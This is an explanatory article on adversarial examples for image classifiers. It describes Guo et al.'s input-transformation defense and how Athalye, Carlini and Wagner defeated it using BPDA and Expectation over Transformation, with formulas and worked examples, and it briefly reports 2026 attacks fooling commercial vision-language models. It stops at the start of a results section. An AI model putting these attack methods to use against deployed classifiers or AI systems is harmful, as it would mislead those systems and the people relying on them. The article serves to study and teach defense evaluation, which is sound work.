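# Guo et al.'s input-transformation defense against adversarial images, and how Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke it

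## Adversarial images and how defenses against them are tested

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, proposed protecting image classifiers from deliberately altered pictures by transforming every picture before classification, for example by cropping it, compressing it or rebuilding it from patches of other photographs. They reported that their best version stopped 60% of strong attacks even when the attacker had a copy of the classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%, using two techniques that recover a usable gradient from a defense that hides it. Researchers still cite the two papers together because they clearly show how a defense that did well in tests where the attacker did not know about it failed once an attacker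 did.

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a label such as "airplane" or "tabby cat". Most of the experiments described here used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that a change too small to notice could switch a network's answer. They also found that an image made to fool one network often fooled others with a different number of layers or different training data, which researchers now call transfer.

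Let $x$ be the original image, represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and let $h$ be the classifier. Guo et al. call an altered image $x'$ an adversarial example of $x$ if $h(x') \neq h(x)$ and $d(x, x') \leq \rho$, where $d$ measures the distance between the two images and $\rho$ is the largest distance allowed. The definition does not depend on how $x'$ is found.

### From a gradient to an altered image

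A network is trained to lower a loss, $\ell(x, y)$, which is high when the network gives the true label $y$ of an image $x$ a low probability. Training uses backpropagation to compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), then shifts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. These responses make up the gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x \ell(x, y)$. To make the classifier less sure of the true label, the attacker slightly brightens pixels whose gradient entries are positive and darkens those whose entries are negative.

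Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\right)$$

The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$. In the best-known example, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, made the network GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

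Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the power of such small changes to the way their effects add up across many inputs. If a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $w^\top x$, adding $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$ to the input raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, each value contributes only 0.0001 on average, but the sum rises by about 15. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for this explanation to hold, and the success of such a crude attack supports their argument. On handwritten digits, with a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, one network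 mislabeled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A gradient is accurate only near the point where one computes it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(x_k, y)\right) \right\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

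Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping keeps each pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original. Guo and colleagues call the iterated method I-FGSM, run it for ten steps and omit the clipping to $\epsilon$ from their formula. When Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on ImageNet, the one-step attack halved a classifier's accuracy at the smallest $\epsilon$ they tried, but became barely more effective as $\epsilon$ grew to 32 on the 255-point scale. The iterated attacks found finer changes that fooled the classifier more often.

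Guo and colleagues also used two attacks that look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. *DeepFool* (2015) repeatedly approximates the boundary between classes as flat and moves the image towards it until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), minimizes the squared length of the change plus a penalty that applies while the original label has the highest score.

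An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The methods are nearly the same, except that a targeted attack lowers the loss for the desired label instead of raising it for the true one. Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* uses this method to make a classifier label a cat image as guacamole in 100 steps, without changing any pixel value by more than 2/255. Guo and colleagues considered only untargeted attacks. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks, which are strictly harder, reasoning that an untargeted attack can succeed through a minor error such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman.

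### How large a change is

Any classifier fails if the attacker may repaint the whole picture. A test therefore needs a perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make, and the result is the robust accuracy: the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. The budget depends on the measure. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, 8/255 for instance. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Guo and colleagues divide this length by the length of the original image and average over all $N$ images, which gives the normalized L2 dissimilarity:

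$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert x_n - x'_n \rVert_2}{\lVert x_n \rVert_2}$$

A gray picture of four pixels, each with the value 0.5, has length $\sqrt{4 \times 0.5^2} = 1$. Shifting every pixel by 0.03, about 8 steps out of 255, produces a change of length $\sqrt{4 \times 0.03^2} = 0.06$. The dissimilarity is the length of the change divided by the length of the picture, which here is 0.06. This is also the average strength that Guo and colleagues aimed for in their tables of results. With the same shift per pixel, adding more pixels of the same gray would not change the dissimilarity, but darkening the picture to pixel values of 0.25 would raise it to 0.12.

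This number is an average, so it describes how strong an attack was over a whole set of images but doesn't limit how much any one image was changed. It also isn't directly comparable with the L2 distances in Athalye and colleagues' paper, which are scaled by the number of pixels, while Guo and colleagues scale theirs by the image's L2 norm.

### What the attacker knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what an attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. In this case, the outcome depended on what the attacker knew. Suppose the defender applies an input transformation $g$ to each image, so that the prediction is $h(g(x))$ instead of $h(x)$.

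In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model, so they must build adversarial examples on another network and rely on them transferring to the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers on Amazon's and Google's online services, sent each classifier 800 queries, and trained imitations on the answers. Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96.19% of the adversarial images built on the imitations, and Google's mislabeled 88.94%.

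Such attacks still work in 2026. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misled ten commercial models that read images, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, in 77.1% of attempts on average. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) kept four models from recognizing a pictured celebrity in 84% to 96% of cases. Classifiers trained to resist attack do better, but they are less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust ImageNet model on the public leaderboard RobustBench gets 78.80% of unaltered pictures right, about twelve points below the best ordinary classifier, and 62.12% under attack with an L∞ budget of 4/255.

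Guo and colleagues' gray-box attacker knows much more, including the network's architecture and all of its weights, but does not know that there is a defense. The attacker computes the gradient of $h$ and builds an image that fools $h$, but the defender runs that image through $g$ first. The gray-box test is therefore less severe than it can easily seem, because the attack is designed against $h$ alone rather than the defended system.

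A white-box attacker knows both $h$ and $g$. Guo and colleagues never define the term, and at one point they use it for a gray-box result, but they describe such an attacker when they write that $g$ should ideally make an attack difficult "even when the adversary knows both". Athalye and colleagues specify that if the defense involves chance, the attacker knows the probabilities and lacks only the outcome of the particular draw.

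That exception comes from an old rule of cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing on military ciphers in 1883, held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defender can replace a key after a leak but can't make a leaked design secret again. Guo and colleagues published the code for their defense. In a randomized defense, the random draw is the closest thing to a key. Guo and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs to criticize defenses that assume a particular kind of attack, since an attacker who learns of such a defense can attack in another way. The same objection applies to a gray-box test, which measures how well a defense works while it stays secret.

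Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier. To compare transformations, they defined a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly after the transformation. Their attacks did not account for the camera, so they concluded that their success rates were only a lower bound on what an attacker who modeled the camera could achieve. A high destruction rate is therefore evidence only about attacks that ignore the transformation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* advised defenders to run a powerful attack directly against the secured model and to check that strong adversarial examples from an unsecured model fail to transfer to it.

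### Gradient masking

Even an attack on the secured model can make a defense look stronger than it is, if the attack depends on gradients and the defense leaves the model without useful ones. Papernot and colleagues named this kind of defense gradient masking. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, explain the flaw with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier reports probabilities, say 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the picture shifts these numbers a little, and the gradient gives the direction that makes "cat" more likely. If the same classifier reports only its most likely label, a tiny change leaves the output at "airplane", so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But the classifier still labels every picture as it did before, so the same adversarial examples exist, and an attacker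 can find them by computing gradients on a different, smooth model and relying on transfer.

Something similar had happened with defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities that a first one assigns. Papernot and colleagues found that the distilled network resisted FGSM when they attacked it directly, but not when they computed the gradients on an undistilled imitation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defense without an imitation. Distillation had inflated the scores that the network converts into probabilities in its last step, and this alone made the standard attack fail. They scaled the scores back down, made two other minor changes, and got the network to assign the label they chose to 96.4% of images.

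Papernot and colleagues' experiments with adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples, show how a tester might notice masking. They trained a digit classifier on FGSM images with an $\epsilon$ of 0.15 and attacked it with an $\epsilon$ of 0.3. The direct attack succeeded on 10.12% of images, while images made on an imitation of the classifier succeeded on 38.54%. The direct attack should have done at least as well, because an attacker who has the network itself can do anything that an attacker with an imitation can. Its lower success rate showed that it was missing adversarial images that existed. When they trained with an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 instead, both attacks succeeded on less than 1.5% of images, so that resistance was at least not an artifact of the direct attack searching badly.

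An adversarial example exists if some image within the budget gets a wrong label, and following a gradient is one way to look for it. The robust accuracy that a test reports is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defense's designer has to show that no attack can succeed, since one successful attack is enough to refute the defense. These problems were already known by 2017. In February of that year, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* reported that every strategy its researchers had tested failed against an attacker who knew of the defense, and it used gradient masking as the example. Guo and colleagues nevertheless asked for a transformation that would be "complex, non-differentiable, and potentially stochastic". These properties make a gradient hard to compute but do not by themselves remove any adversarial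 examples.

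## The defense: five image transformations and what their tests showed

Guo and colleagues divided existing defenses into model-specific ones, which change how a network learns, and model-agnostic ones, which leave the network unchanged and try to clean the image. They thought existing cleaning methods were too simple to remove enough of a perturbation, so they looked for stronger ones that would still leave the image recognizable. They compared three simple transformations (cropping, coarser colors and JPEG compression) with two more elaborate ones, total variation minimization and image quilting. They presented the results as a poster at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference.

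### Cropping, coarser colors and JPEG

The cropping defense cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels out of a 224 by 224 picture, enlarges each to full size, classifies all of them and averages the predictions. Each square covers about 16% of the picture. An attacker fits a perturbation to exact positions in the network's input, but cropping shifts the perturbation and enlarging stretches it.

The idea of reducing color depth came from *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017). A digital picture usually stores 8 bits, or 256 levels, for each color channel. Xu and colleagues hypothesized that a classifier doesn't need this much detail and that removing some would give an attacker fewer opportunities. Guo and colleagues reduced pictures to 3 bits. In their released code, this means rounding each value to the nearest eighth. If an attacker shifts a value from 0.50 to 0.53, rounding returns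 it to 0.50. But an equal shift from 0.55 to 0.58 crosses a rounding boundary and becomes a jump from 0.50 to 0.625. Rounding therefore removes most small changes and magnifies the rest. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Xu and colleagues acknowledged that squeezing alone was not a reliable defense and concentrated on using it to detect adversarial examples.

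JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of wave patterns within small blocks of the picture, and it rounds fine patterns more coarsely than broad ones. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, noted that the photographs in most image collections are already JPEGs. An adversarial change probably moves a picture out of the set of images that JPEG can produce, so compressing it again might move it back. They tried this on ImageNet at quality 75 out of 100, the setting Guo and colleagues later used. FGSM changes of 1/255 per pixel value cut a network's accuracy from 58% to 23%, and compression raised it to 48%. With changes of 10/255, accuracy fell to 9% and compression raised it only to 17%.

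As a control, Dziugaite and colleagues also took the changes that JPEG had made to each adversarial picture, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the picture as noise. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the recovery had depended on the structure of JPEG's changes and not merely on disturbing the perturbation. They called JPEG "far from a solution", even though their attack did not account for the compression.

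### Total variation minimization

This method discards about half of the pixel values at random, then builds the simplest picture that roughly agrees with the rest. Guo and colleagues call it "total variance minimization", but the established name is total variation, a measure that image processing has used for removing noise since the early 1990s. Let $x$ be the incoming picture, $z$ the reconstruction, and $M$ a random mask with a 1 for every value to keep and a 0 for every value to drop. The defense solves

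$$\min_{z} \; \lVert M \odot (z - x) \rVert_2 + \lambda_{\mathrm{TV}} \cdot \mathrm{TV}_2(z)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so the first term penalizes disagreement with the kept values only. The weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{TV}}$, set to 0.03, balances agreement against simplicity. The formula in the paper has $(1 - X)$ in place of $M$, although the text keeps a pixel where $X = 1$. Read together, they would compare the reconstruction with the discarded values. The code that Guo and colleagues released resolves the contradiction: its solver uses a pixel's own value only where the mask is 1 and fills in the others from their neighbors.

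The total variation adds up the differences between neighboring rows and between neighboring columns in each color channel $k$:

$$\mathrm{TV}_2(z) = \sum_{k} \left[ \sum_{i \geq 2} \lVert z(i,:,k) - z(i-1,:,k) \rVert_2 + \sum_{j \geq 2} \lVert z(:,j,k) - z(:,j-1,k) \rVert_2 \right]$$

A small example shows why this measure penalizes adversarial noise. In a gray picture of 4 by 4 pixels whose left half has the value 0.4 and whose right half has 0.6, the only adjacent columns that differ are the middle two. They differ by 0.2 in each of four rows, so the total variation is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.2^2} = 0.4$. A faint checkerboard that moves every pixel of a uniform gray picture up or down by 0.03 makes all neighbors differ by 0.06. Each of the three pairs of adjacent rows and three pairs of adjacent columns then contributes $\sqrt{4 \times 0.06^2} = 0.12$, for a total of 0.72. A method that minimizes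 total variation can therefore reduce it more by smoothing away the barely visible checkerboard than by smoothing away the plain edge.

In Guo and colleagues' example images, the perturbation almost vanished from plain backgrounds. The method also altered textured areas, where real detail looks much like noise. The researchers expected these changes to do little harm, since nobody had designed them to fool a classifier.

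### Image quilting

Quilting rebuilds the whole picture from pieces of other photographs. Alexei Efros and William Freeman introduced it in 2001 to synthesize textures. For the defense, Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from random places in ImageNet's training photographs, which no attacker had altered. For each position on a grid, the algorithm finds the $K$ patches in this collection closest to the corresponding patch of the incoming picture, picks one at random and puts it there. Neighboring patches overlap by two pixels in the released code, and a minimum graph cut finds the least visible seam through each overlap. With these settings, a picture takes about 5,300 patches.

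Quilting is appealing because the finished picture contains only clean pixels. The attacker still has some influence, because the altered picture determines which patches are closest. Guo and colleagues thought the patch collection was unlikely to contain structures like those in adversarial images. They set $K$ to 1 in their first two experiments, which makes quilting deterministic, and to 10 in the others. Quilting was too slow to run during training, so they transformed the training pictures in advance.

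### The argument from non-differentiability and randomness

Guo and colleagues considered it critical whether an attacker could incorporate a transformation into an attack. For example, they thought median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its surroundings, was probably a weak defense. Backpropagation works through a median filter, so an attacker can treat the filter and the classifier as one longer network and run any of the usual attacks on it.

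Total variation minimization and quilting make it much harder for an attacker to find a useful gradient. Total variation minimization outputs the solution to an optimization problem that changes with every random mask, and there is no simple formula to differentiate. Quilting makes a discrete choice between patches, so a small change to a pixel usually leaves the selected patch the same and occasionally swaps it for a different one. The attacker doesn't learn which direction to move in from either method. The graph cut in quilting adds another discrete step, which makes it harder to replace the choice of patch with a smooth approximation.

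Even an attacker with a usable gradient must settle on an image $x'$ before the defender makes the random draw $r$ that determines the transformation $g_r$. The prediction $h(g_r(x'))$ therefore has to be wrong for most possible draws. With ten candidates for each of 5,300 patches, there are far too many combinations to check. Guo and colleagues argued that changing the prediction for a whole distribution of images is harder than changing it for a single image.

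If the argument held, the defender could publish the entire design and the attacker would still have no efficient way to search for a perturbation. Guo and colleagues contrasted this with adversarial training, which prepares a network for one particular attack and produces a network the attacker can still differentiate. They expected transformations to work against many attacks because they don't depend on how the attacker made the perturbation. They also suggested extending the approach to speech recognition by rebuilding a recording's spectrogram from clean patches.

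### Transforming pictures only at test time

In the first experiment, the attacker had a copy of an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and the defender ran the same network on transformed pictures. Without a transformation, FGSM succeeded 80–90% of the time and the other attacks almost always succeeded. Averaging over random crops raised accuracy to 40–60%, depending on the attack, and total variation minimization and quilting raised it to 30–40%. None of the defenses fully restored the network's 76% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

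Cropping had an advantage in this comparison because the network had been trained on randomly cropped and rescaled images, as is standard practice, but never on quilted ones. Quilting severely reduced accuracy even on unattacked images. But accuracy with quilting hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger, which suggested that quilting removed much of the perturbation and that the remaining errors came mainly from the unfamiliar look of quilted images.

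### Retraining the networks

Guo and colleagues therefore trained new ResNet-50 networks on transformed images and tested them on the same adversarial images as before. All the transformations now worked much better. Quilting stopped 80–90% of attacks of every kind, even at a normalized L2 dissimilarity close to 0.08.

This was a black-box test, because the attacker made the images on the original network and the defender used a different one. The new networks were better at classifying transformed images, but the perturbations also had to transfer to weights the attacker had not designed them for. Either or both could have caused the improvement, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

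Guo et al. also combined the defenses and tried them with other network architectures. One combination gave half the weight to a quilted version of the picture and divided the other half among ten total variation reconstructions, each with a new random mask. Combining defenses added 1–2% to accuracy, and changing the architecture added 2–3%. The best combination used cropping, total variation minimization and quilting with the Inception-v4 network. Its accuracy was about 71% against all four attacks, which lowered it by at most 6%. Inception-v4 is also more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures, which may explain part of its lead.

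Athalye and colleagues reproduced the high accuracies with another network, Inception-v3, before they broke the defense. They write that the strongest transformations kept accuracy above 60% against attacks with a dissimilarity of 0.01, which are much weaker than those in the table below.

### Attacking the retrained networks

In the most demanding experiment, the attacker had access to the retrained networks. Guo and colleagues ran the four attacks on each network, passed the resulting images through the matching transformation and measured accuracy. They compared the results with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples that target several other networks as well as itself. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had proposed this method earlier in 2017, and Guo and colleagues considered it the best learning-based defense. All attacks aimed for an average dissimilarity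 of 0.06, and the figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Defense | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41 | 49.52 | 43.89 | 44.92 | 41.06 |
| Total variation minimization | 66.29 | 31.37 | 40.99 | 44.69 | 48.41 |
| Quilting | 69.66 | 39.55 | 33.22 | 34.54 | 30.51 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3 | 69.15 | 5.07 | 1.84 | 22.23 |

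The adversarially trained network did best against FGSM, the attack used to generate its training examples, but failed almost completely against I-FGSM and DeepFool. Reducing color depth and compressing with JPEG proved weak in this experiment. The other three transformations gave more even results across attacks, with accuracies between about 30% and 50%. Combining them raised accuracy against DeepFool to 51.51%, compared with 1.84% for the adversarially trained network. On unaltered images, the networks retrained on transformed images scored 6 to 11 points below an ordinary ResNet-50.

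The comparison with adversarial training is less fair than it looks. An adversarially trained network has no transformation in front of it, so an attack on the network is an attack on the entire defense. DeepFool's 1.84% comes from such an attack. For the other three defenses in the table, and for the combination that scored 51.51%, the attacker computed gradients through the network but left out the transformation that the defender would apply. The released code generates the adversarial images this way, loading ordinary pictures and attacking the retrained network without the transformation.

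The same omission limits what we can learn from the experiment about why the transformations worked. Guo and colleagues concluded that randomness was "particularly crucial", and their ranking fits that, since cropping is random and did well, while color reduction and JPEG are deterministic and did badly. The ranking does not support their other claim, that being hard to differentiate also helps a defense. Transformations that rely on rounding did badly even though rounding has no useful gradient, and cropping did well even though it is easy to differentiate. More importantly, nobody in these tests tried to differentiate through any transformation, so a missing gradient could not have stopped the attacks.

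The results for total variation minimization also call for caution. FGSM, the crudest attack, did the most damage there, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, usually one of the strongest, did the least. The stronger attacks probably found delicate changes tailored to the network without the defense, which the smoothing then removed. The way Guo and colleagues set the attack strength may have added to this effect. They let the Carlini-Wagner attack find a small change and then multiplied it to reach the desired size, by 126 in the released settings for total variation minimization. An attack allowed to make changes of the full size from the start could have looked for ones that survive smoothing.

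### The missing test

None of the attacks described in the paper included the transformation. The released code contains one partial exception that the paper doesn't mention, a Carlini-Wagner attack with the comment "Modified with TV minimization, random cropping, and random pixel dropping". By default, this attack drops half of the input values at random at each step and favors perturbations with low total variation. This would help an attacker prepare for the random mask, but the attack never runs the reconstruction that follows the mask, and it has no counterpart to quilting. The paper doesn't make clear whether its reported figures come from this version.

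Researchers had already run the missing kind of test on a simpler transformation. Several months before Guo and colleagues posted their paper, He and colleagues attacked classifiers that reduce color depth, using images designed to survive the reduction (*Adversarial Example Defenses*, June 2017). On handwritten digits reduced to black and white, they fooled the classifier on every image, but they had to make larger changes, raising the average L2 distance from 1.38 to 3.86. They also produced adversarial examples for small color photographs reduced to 3 bits, the depth that Guo and colleagues chose.

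Guo and colleagues criticized model-specific defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle and aimed for a defense that would still work when the attacker had information about it. But they reported no attack designed specifically against their transformations. They planned to extend the defenses to tasks such as speech recognition and to combine them with ensemble adversarial training.

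## The attack: how Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated the transformations

In February 2018, three months after Guo et al. posted their defense, Athalye et al. ran the white-box test that the defense had lacked. Their attack still needed a gradient, but Guo et al. had favored transformations that don't provide one.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that results from a defense's design, whether or not the designer intended it. Masking can instead arise through training, as it did in the digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained on weak FGSM images.

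Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a non-differentiable step, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients change with every random draw, so a gradient computed for one draw is a poor guide to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defense feeds the output of one computation into the next many times. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the stages, so the gradient can become too small or too large to be much use to an attacker. For example, a hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000.

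Guo et al.'s transformations produce shattered gradients and stochastic gradients. Reducing color depth and compressing with JPEG shatter the gradient because they round values. Cropping is easy to differentiate but random. Total variation minimization and quilting are both random and hard to differentiate, which is why Guo et al. expected them to be the strongest.

### BPDA: a stand-in for the missing derivative

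Let $f$ be a number that the attacker wants to lower, such as the loss for the target label, computed from whatever picture reaches the network. The defended network receives $g(x)$, so the attacker needs the gradient of $f(g(x))$ with respect to $x$. The chain rule splits this gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^\top \; \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The second factor describes how $f$ responds to changes in the transformed picture, and ordinary backpropagation through the network computes it. Only the first factor, $J_g(x)$, is missing. It is a table of how each output pixel of the transformation responds to each input pixel. For rounding, every entry is zero, except at the boundaries between levels, where the derivative doesn't exist.

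Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) fills in the missing factor with the derivative of a smooth function that resembles $g$. For an input transformation the simplest choice is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. Its table of derivatives is the identity matrix, which drops out of the product:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The attacker runs the real transformation, computes the network's gradient at the transformed picture $g(x)$, uses that gradient to adjust the original picture $x$, and repeats the process with the adjusted picture. The gray-box attacks in Guo et al.'s experiments used the same network's gradient but computed it at $x$ instead of $g(x)$, a difference that can be a single line of code.

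A picture of two pixels is enough to see the method work. Suppose the defense rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 1/7, which leaves eight levels, and the classifier then subtracts pixel 1 from pixel 2. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The picture (0.45, 0.55) becomes (3/7, 4/7), with a score of 1/7. Moving either pixel slightly changes nothing after rounding, so the true gradient is zero. With the identity as the stand-in, the gradient is (−1, 1), and the attacker lowers the score by raising pixel 1 and lowering pixel 2. Steps of 0.02 per pixel give:

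| Step | Picture | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.45, 0.55) | (3/7, 4/7) | 1/7 |
| 1 | (0.47, 0.53) | (3/7, 4/7) | 1/7 |
| 2 | (0.49, 0.51) | (3/7, 4/7) | 1/7 |
| 3 | (0.51, 0.49) | (4/7, 3/7) | −1/7 |

The first two steps have no visible effect. On the third, both pixels cross the boundary at 0.5 and the class flips.

The approximation is reasonable because an attack moves many pixels by a finite distance, and over such a move rounding behaves, on average, like the identity. This holds even though $g(x) \approx x$ doesn't determine the derivative of $g$ at a single point. Rounding stays close to the identity everywhere, yet its derivative is zero almost everywhere. If the attacker raises a large number of evenly distributed pixel values by 0.06, about 42% of them cross a rounding boundary, and each of those jumps by 1/7. The average change after rounding is 0.42 × 1/7,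 or 0.06, the same as before rounding.

A defender can't easily prevent the identity approximation from working, because the network still has to recognize the transformed picture. The transformation must therefore preserve most of what the network uses, and the more it preserves, the better the identity approximates it. A transformation that changed the picture beyond recognition would defeat the approximation but also make the classifier useless. Quilting comes closest to doing this, so the identity approximates it less well than it approximates JPEG compression. Athalye and colleagues write that each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors average out well enough over many steps.

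In 2013, Bengio, Léonard and Courville described the straight-through estimator, a method used in training neural networks. BPDA with the identity function applies essentially the same method to images. BPDA also allows other approximations, which an attacker needs when a defense changes the format of its input. Thermometer encoding, another ICLR 2018 defense, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 with ten levels becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp when computing gradients. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% at an L∞ budget of 0.031, compared with 50% under the attack devised by the encoding's designers.

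The real transformation has to stay in the forward pass. An attacker who replaces it in both the forward and backward passes is optimizing against a different system, and the resulting image may not fool the real one. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth stand-in in both passes, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend, a defense that cleans images with a generative model.

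### EOT: averaging over the random draws

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. Athalye had introduced it with other co-authors in July 2017, before Guo et al. posted their paper, to make adversarial examples that survive changes such as a new camera angle. If a defense draws a transformation $t$ at random from a distribution $T$, the attacker tries to lower the average of $f$ over all the possible draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

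$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[ f(t(x)) \right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[ \nabla_x f(t(x)) \right] \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

With finitely many transformations, the first equality holds because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives. The attacker can't compute the full average but can estimate it from $k$ randomly drawn transformations, with new draws at every step.

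Random pixel dropout, the first stage of total variation minimization, shows why the attack averages gradients. If the defense sets each pixel in the two-pixel example to zero with probability 1/2, and there is no rounding, four outcomes are equally likely. The gradient is (−1, 1) if both pixels survive, (−1, 0) or (0, 1) if only one does, and (0, 0) if neither does. An attacker who relies on one draw learns about both pixels only a quarter of the time. The average of the four gradients is (−1/2, 1/2), which points in the same direction as the gradient without dropout.

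Most masks have nearly the same effect on a full-size picture, although the enormous number of possible masks was the core of Guo et al.'s case for randomness. In the earlier example, small shifts to 150,528 pixel values raised a weighted sum by about 15. If all the weights have the same size and the defense drops half of the values at random, the rise is about 7.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 from one mask to another. The attacker doesn't need to know the mask because so many small contributions survive whichever one is used. The picture's own contribution to the sum also falls by about half, so dropout gives the defender no relative advantage. Real networks aren't linear, and the reconstruction adds further complications, but the example shows why the number of possible masks is a poor guide to how hard the attack is.

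Athalye and colleagues' results on two other randomized defenses support this. They attacked stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units inside the network, and got useful gradients by averaging ten draws per step. Cihang Xie and colleagues had defended an ImageNet classifier by randomly resizing and padding each picture, and had dismissed an attack over a large number of random patterns as "computationally impossible". Xie and colleagues' own strongest attack used a small, fixed set of patterns and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce this to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Guo and colleagues were right that fooling a classifier over a whole distribution of pictures is harder than fooling it on one, but the extra work was mostly computing more gradients.

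### Applying the techniques to the five transformations

The choice of technique follows from what hides the gradient in each case:

| Transformation | Obstacle | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Random position | EOT |
| Coarser colors | Rounding | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | Rounding | BPDA with the identity |
| Total variation minimization | Random mask and an optimization problem | EOT and BPDA |
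| Image quilting | Random choice among discrete patches | EOT and BPDA |

To combine the two, the attacker makes $k$ random draws $r_1, \dots, r_k$, runs the real transformation with each, computes the network's gradient at each of the resulting pictures and averages:

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g_{r_i}(x)}$$

For quilting, this means BPDA requires only the quilted image and the assumption that it resembles the input image. The attacker never differentiates the patch search or the graph cut, and doesn't need a smooth approximation of either.

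The February version of the attack paper describes attacking total variation minimization and quilting with BPDA alone, and the July version adds EOT. Both versions report 0% accuracy, so they don't show how much EOT's averaging over random draws contributed. BPDA may do some of this averaging by itself, because an attack that makes a new random draw at each of several hundred steps also covers many draws.

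### The result

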